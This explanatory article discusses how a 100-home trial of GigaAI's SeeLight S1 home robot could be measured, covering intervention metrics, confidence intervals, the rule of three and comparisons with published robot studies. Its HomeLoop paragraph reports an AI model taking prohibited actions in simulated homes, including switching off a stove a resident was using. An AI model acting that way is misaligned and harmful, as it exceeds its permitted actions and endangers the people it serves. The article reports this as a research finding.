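|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeLight S1 family trial | Wuhan families, free of charge | Not published | Guidance on use, remote control not mentioned | Data from tasks, with consent | No families known, 100 robots reportedly in workers' housing | Nothing yet |
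| X Square and 58.com | Customers in Shenzhen and Beijing, 149 yuan a visit | Three hours | Cleaner, engineer and remote operators | Images masked on the robot, according to the company | About 200 households by June | Slow and noisy, sometimes better than expected |
| 1X NEO | American customers, $20,000 or $499 a month | Permanently, or while they pay rent | Remote operators | Operators see through the robot's cameras, with limits set by the owner | Not published | No owners' reviews found |
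| Tau Robotics | Customers in San Francisco, about $30 an hour | One visit at a time | Full remote control | To be used for training, terms not published | Not published | Nothing published |
| Figure | No family, Figure rented the homes | Separate test trials | Staff could step in, but the trial then failed | Training relies heavily on recordings of people | 30 rented homes | No residents, 56% success in Figure's own test |
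| Sunday Robotics | 50 selected households, price not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | None known | Nothing yet |

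## What could a trial in 100 homes show?

If GigaAI published full results, the family trial could show roughly how often the SeeLight S1 finishes common chores, and whether families still use it once the novelty has worn off. It couldn't show that the robot is safe, because even if nobody got hurt in any of the 100 homes, the true injury rate could be as high as 3% of homes. GigaAI hasn't announced what it will measure or whether it will publish the results.

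### What to measure

Six measures would tell a family most of what it needs to know:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chores finished without intervention | Chores completed with no human help, divided by all chores requested | Leaving out abandoned requests raises it |
| Interventions per hour | Times a person helps, corrects or restarts the robot, divided by the hours it works | Including idle hours lowers it |
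| Time per chore | The robot's time from request to finished job, divided by a person's time for the same job | Timing only the successes hides the slowest attempts |
| Breakages and injuries | Incidents of each severity, per home and per 100 hours of work | Families may not mention a chipped bowl |
| Lasting use | Average hours of use per home in week 12, compared with week 1 | Leaving out families that gave up raises it |
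| Household time saved | A person's time for the chore, minus all the time people spend preparing, watching, helping and cleaning up | Ignoring supervision raises it |

An intervention counts whether a relative, a visiting engineer or a remote operator steps in.

The last measure probably matters most to a busy family. Suppose that folding a load of laundry takes a person 15 minutes. If the robot needs three minutes of preparation, two rescues of two minutes each and a minute of refolding, the family saves seven minutes. But if the robot takes an hour and a parent has to watch it the whole time because there is a toddler in the home, the family loses at least 45 minutes.

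A success rate also depends on how much time the robot gets. In *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from practice, Physical Intelligence gave two fixed arms 200 seconds to fold and stack a T-shirt or a pair of shorts. In another task, assembling boxes, most failures were timeouts, so a longer limit would have raised the success rate without improving the robot. The company therefore also measured throughput, the number of successes per hour. For T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already close to its maximum before the last stage of training, but throughput still rose significantly.

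Human help also needs two figures, the total time and the number of interventions. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes robots from the company Ultra that packed orders in a warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. They could have intervened once or a hundred times for ten seconds each, and a family would much prefer one long interruption. Another Physical Intelligence partner, Weave, which folds laundry for a San Francisco laundromat, avoids this problem by counting interventions per full load.

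GigaAI would also have to publish the rules of its tests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored from 22% to 85% on one set of 42 robot tasks, depending on the software around it and the test conditions. The paper also warns that software for judging whether a robot has succeeded is biased towards reporting success. If the S1's own software judged its work, GigaAI would need people to check a sample.

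### Comparing week 1 with week 12

Suppose the robot finishes 60% of the chores it is given in the first week and 85% in the twelfth. GigaAI's updates may have improved the robot, but the family may also have learned which requests work. Or they may have stopped asking for the chores it kept getting wrong, which would raise the completion rate while the robot became less useful.

A fixed test would help separate these explanations. In the week-long study *Independence in the Home* (2023), a man with quadriplegia used a wearable device to control a mobile robot. He tried many tasks, but every day he repeated one demanding sequence involving a blanket, a tissue and some rubbish. He also rated his workload after each task and at the end of each day. GigaAI could have every family ask its robot for the same breakfast once a week, with the food in the same place.

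In July, 房 and colleagues reported that the S1 would enter homes in batches. If GigaAI sent each update to a random half of the homes two weeks before the rest, it could compare the halves to see what the update changed. Otherwise, results from several versions of the robot would get mixed.

### How precise would the results be?

Suppose GigaAI counts a chore as reliable in a home if the robot finishes it without help in at least nine of ten set attempts, and that 80 of the 100 homes pass. The true share among similar homes could be somewhat higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 such studies. For a share *p* of *n* homes, a standard version known as the Wilson interval is:

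(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

If the robot worked in 80 of 100 homes, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 71% to 87%. That is narrow enough to distinguish a robot that works in most homes from one that works in half of them, but too wide to show an improvement from 78% to 82%.

The trial is supposed to cover diverse families, but its results for each type of family would be much less precise than the overall result. If 15 of the homes had pets and 12 of those passed, the share would again be 80%, but the interval would run from about 55% to 93%. GigaAI would need about 60 homes with pets to estimate the share to within ten percentage points. There might be only five homes with both a pet and a baby, and if four of them passed, the interval would run from 38% to 96%.

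These intervals reflect only chance. They don't correct for the enthusiasm of people who volunteer, or for a company that picks large, tidy flats.

### If nobody gets hurt

Suppose that the robot would injure someone in a share *r* of all homes during a trial of this length. The chance of seeing no injuries in *n* homes is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

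(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If no one is injured during a trial, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the share of homes with an injury at about three divided by the number of homes. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 homes, the limit is about 3%. If GigaAI then sold 10,000 robots to similar families, injuries in about 300 homes over the same length of time would still be consistent with the trial. To lower the limit to one home in 1,000, GigaAI would need a trial of 3,000 homes with no injuries.

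The annual limit also depends on how long the trial lasts. A hundred homes for three months add up to 25 years of use, so if the risk stayed constant, the limit would be 3/25, or about 12 injuries a year for every 100 homes. For the 15 homes with pets, the limit during the trial would be about 18% (the shortcut, which is less accurate for small groups, gives 20%).

A trial in 100 homes with no injuries wouldn't be strong evidence that the robot won't hurt anyone, though this doesn't mean that it's likely to. GigaAI could learn more by also recording near misses, such as emergency stops, unexpected contact with a person and dropped hot food, because these are probably much more common than injuries.

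### Why 9,000 breakfasts aren't 9,000 separate tests

Daily breakfasts in 100 homes would add up to 9,000 attempts in 90 days, but attempts in the same kitchen aren't independent. If the robot can't grip a family's recessed fridge handle on Monday, it will probably fail on Tuesday too, and the second failure adds almost no information about other homes. If 85% of attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would therefore be wider than the 84% to 86% calculated for independent attempts.

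Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent attempts the data is worth. If there are *N* attempts in total and *m* in each home, the effective number is:

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how alike the results within a home are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different homes, and 1 if every attempt in a home ends the same way. At *ρ* = 0.3, an illustrative value, the 9,000 breakfasts give about as much information as 325 independent ones, and the interval widens to 81–88%. Doubling the number of homes would double that 325, but doubling the trial to 180 days would raise it only to 329. A longer trial would still be better for studying long-term use.

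The same problem affects safety claims. By the rule of three, 9,000 breakfasts without an injury would suggest a risk below one in 3,000 breakfasts. But if the main danger involves a crawling baby and only four homes have one, that danger would be absent from most of those breakfasts. Results could also cluster by robot. If GigaAI moved each of 20 robots through five homes, one faulty gripper could spoil the results in all five.

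*HomeLoop* (2026), a study in simulated homes, shows how misleading results from a single home can be. The researchers tested Gemma, an AI model from Google, on the same household tasks in their main test house and ten other homes. Its success rate was 60.3% in the main house and 42.0% in the others. Gemma did nothing prohibited in the main house, but it took prohibited actions in 15 runs in the other homes. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers tried one cooking task, Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was using it. A simulation can't give a failure rate for the S1, but the result is a good reason to give more weight to the number of different homes than to the number of breakfasts.

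### What careful reporting looks like

Physical Intelligence's tests in unfamiliar homes are a useful example for this trial. In *π0.5* (2025), Black, Brown and colleagues tested wheeled, two-armed robots in three real homes that weren't in the training data, as well as in mock kitchens and bedrooms. They usually ran ten trials per task and published the scoring rules. When comparing AI models, they alternated between the models so that a change in the room wouldn't favour one, and reported whether the differences were statistically significant.

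They gave the robots points for each step of a task. Putting four dishes in a sink was worth eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for placing it. A robot that picked up all four but dropped one on the floor would get seven points, or 88%, but would fail a pass-or-fail test like Figure's. Points are better for showing engineers where a robot goes wrong, but a pass-or-fail result is closer to what a family mostly wants to know, which is whether the dishes are in the sink.

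In a separate test, the robot had to pick one named object out of five and put it in a drawer or sink. Physical Intelligence's summary, also called *π0.5* (2025), gives success rates of 83% for familiar types of object and 94% for unfamiliar ones, such as a funnel. The higher rate is more likely due to a difference between the tests than to novelty, since the test with unfamiliar objects used only the drawer.

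Black and colleagues also described typical failures. The robot failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, blocked its own view of a spill with its arm, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. But they excluded trials they cancelled because of robot faults, lack of time or other causes. That is reasonable when comparing AI models, but in a home trial, a breakdown halfway through the washing-up counts as a failure.

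*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's newest named model in 14 scenarios across four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Each scenario had three to six instructions, and the researchers reported the share of instructions the robot followed, which is an easier standard than finishing whole scenarios. Across the paper's experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The researchers acknowledge that they have so much training data that they can't always tell which tasks are truly new.

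They also compared the model with ten expert operators, who remotely controlled the same arms to fold a shirt. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. The operators made only 30 attempts between them, which gives an interval of roughly 63% to 90% for their success rate, so the two may be less evenly matched than they look. A family, though, would compare the robot with someone folding the shirt by hand.

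Much publicity about home robots omits this detail. Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without help, but gave no error rate or number of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

Academic researchers published results from real homes before these companies did. In *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues tested a system called Dobb-E on 109 tasks in ten homes over about 30 days. After a person spent five minutes demonstrating each task in the home, the robot succeeded 81% of the time. In January 2024, Liu, Orru and colleagues published tests of OK-Robot, which combined existing AI models and needed no demonstrations. It succeeded 58.5% of the time when moving objects in ten homes, and 82% of the time in less cluttered rooms. That gap shows how much a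 company could raise its robot's success rate by choosing families with tidy homes.

### Has anyone done this for months?

There seems to be no published study of a robot doing chores for ordinary families for 12 weeks. The best evidence on repeated use comes from people with severe disabilities, who have much more to gain from a slow robot. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes how Henry Evans used a robot at home for seven days to do 59 different tasks, including shaving, feeding himself yogurt and flipping a light switch. He controlled it himself, so the study is better evidence of how useful a robot's arms are than of how well a robot works on its own. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) still found that relatively few robots that handle objects had been used repeatedly in homes.

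A longer study, *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), lasted six weeks. Participants took home a small social robot called Blossom, which guided them through mental health exercises. Its risks are very different from those of a robot that carries hot soup, but GigaAI could copy the study's record-keeping. The system logged when the robot was turned on or off and when people changed its settings. Participants also answered surveys and gave an interview when they returned the equipment. A power log would show whether a family had stopped using its S1, even if they were too polite to say so.

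### Is it worth running if GigaAI publishes nothing?

A trial in 100 homes could help GigaAI find faults in its robots. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a fault that affects 3% of homes has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 of them, compared with a 3% chance in a single model apartment. If a robot gets stuck on a door sill even once, engineers can work on a fix without knowing the precise failure rate. Shafiullah and colleagues found that homes presented many problems that laboratories lack or researchers ignore.

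Data from working robots can also improve them directly. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to its model's early training, interventions per laundry load fell by half and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Black and colleagues found that their robots did better in unfamiliar mock homes as the training data covered more locations. With 104 locations, their model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. GigaAI's robots might not improve as much, but 100 homes is a sensible number to try. Any improvements would benefit future customers even if they never saw the trial's results.

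People outside GigaAI would learn much less. The company could release footage of a breakfast the robot had made without revealing whether it took one attempt or ten. A family deciding whether to buy an S1 might be reassured by an advertisement that said "tested in 100 homes", but couldn't tell how much supervision the robot needed. Regulators writing safety standards wouldn't hear about near misses, and other companies might repeat the same mistakes.

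GigaAI has commercial reasons to keep its recordings and training methods private, but it could publish a one-page table of counts without revealing either. The table would need to give the number of homes that started and finished the trial, the chores requested and completed, the interventions, the injuries and the hours of use each week. The company already publishes unflattering figures for the Maker H01, so this isn't an unrealistic request. But it should announce the measures before delivering the first robot. Otherwise, it could wait for the results and publish only the ones that make the S1 look good.
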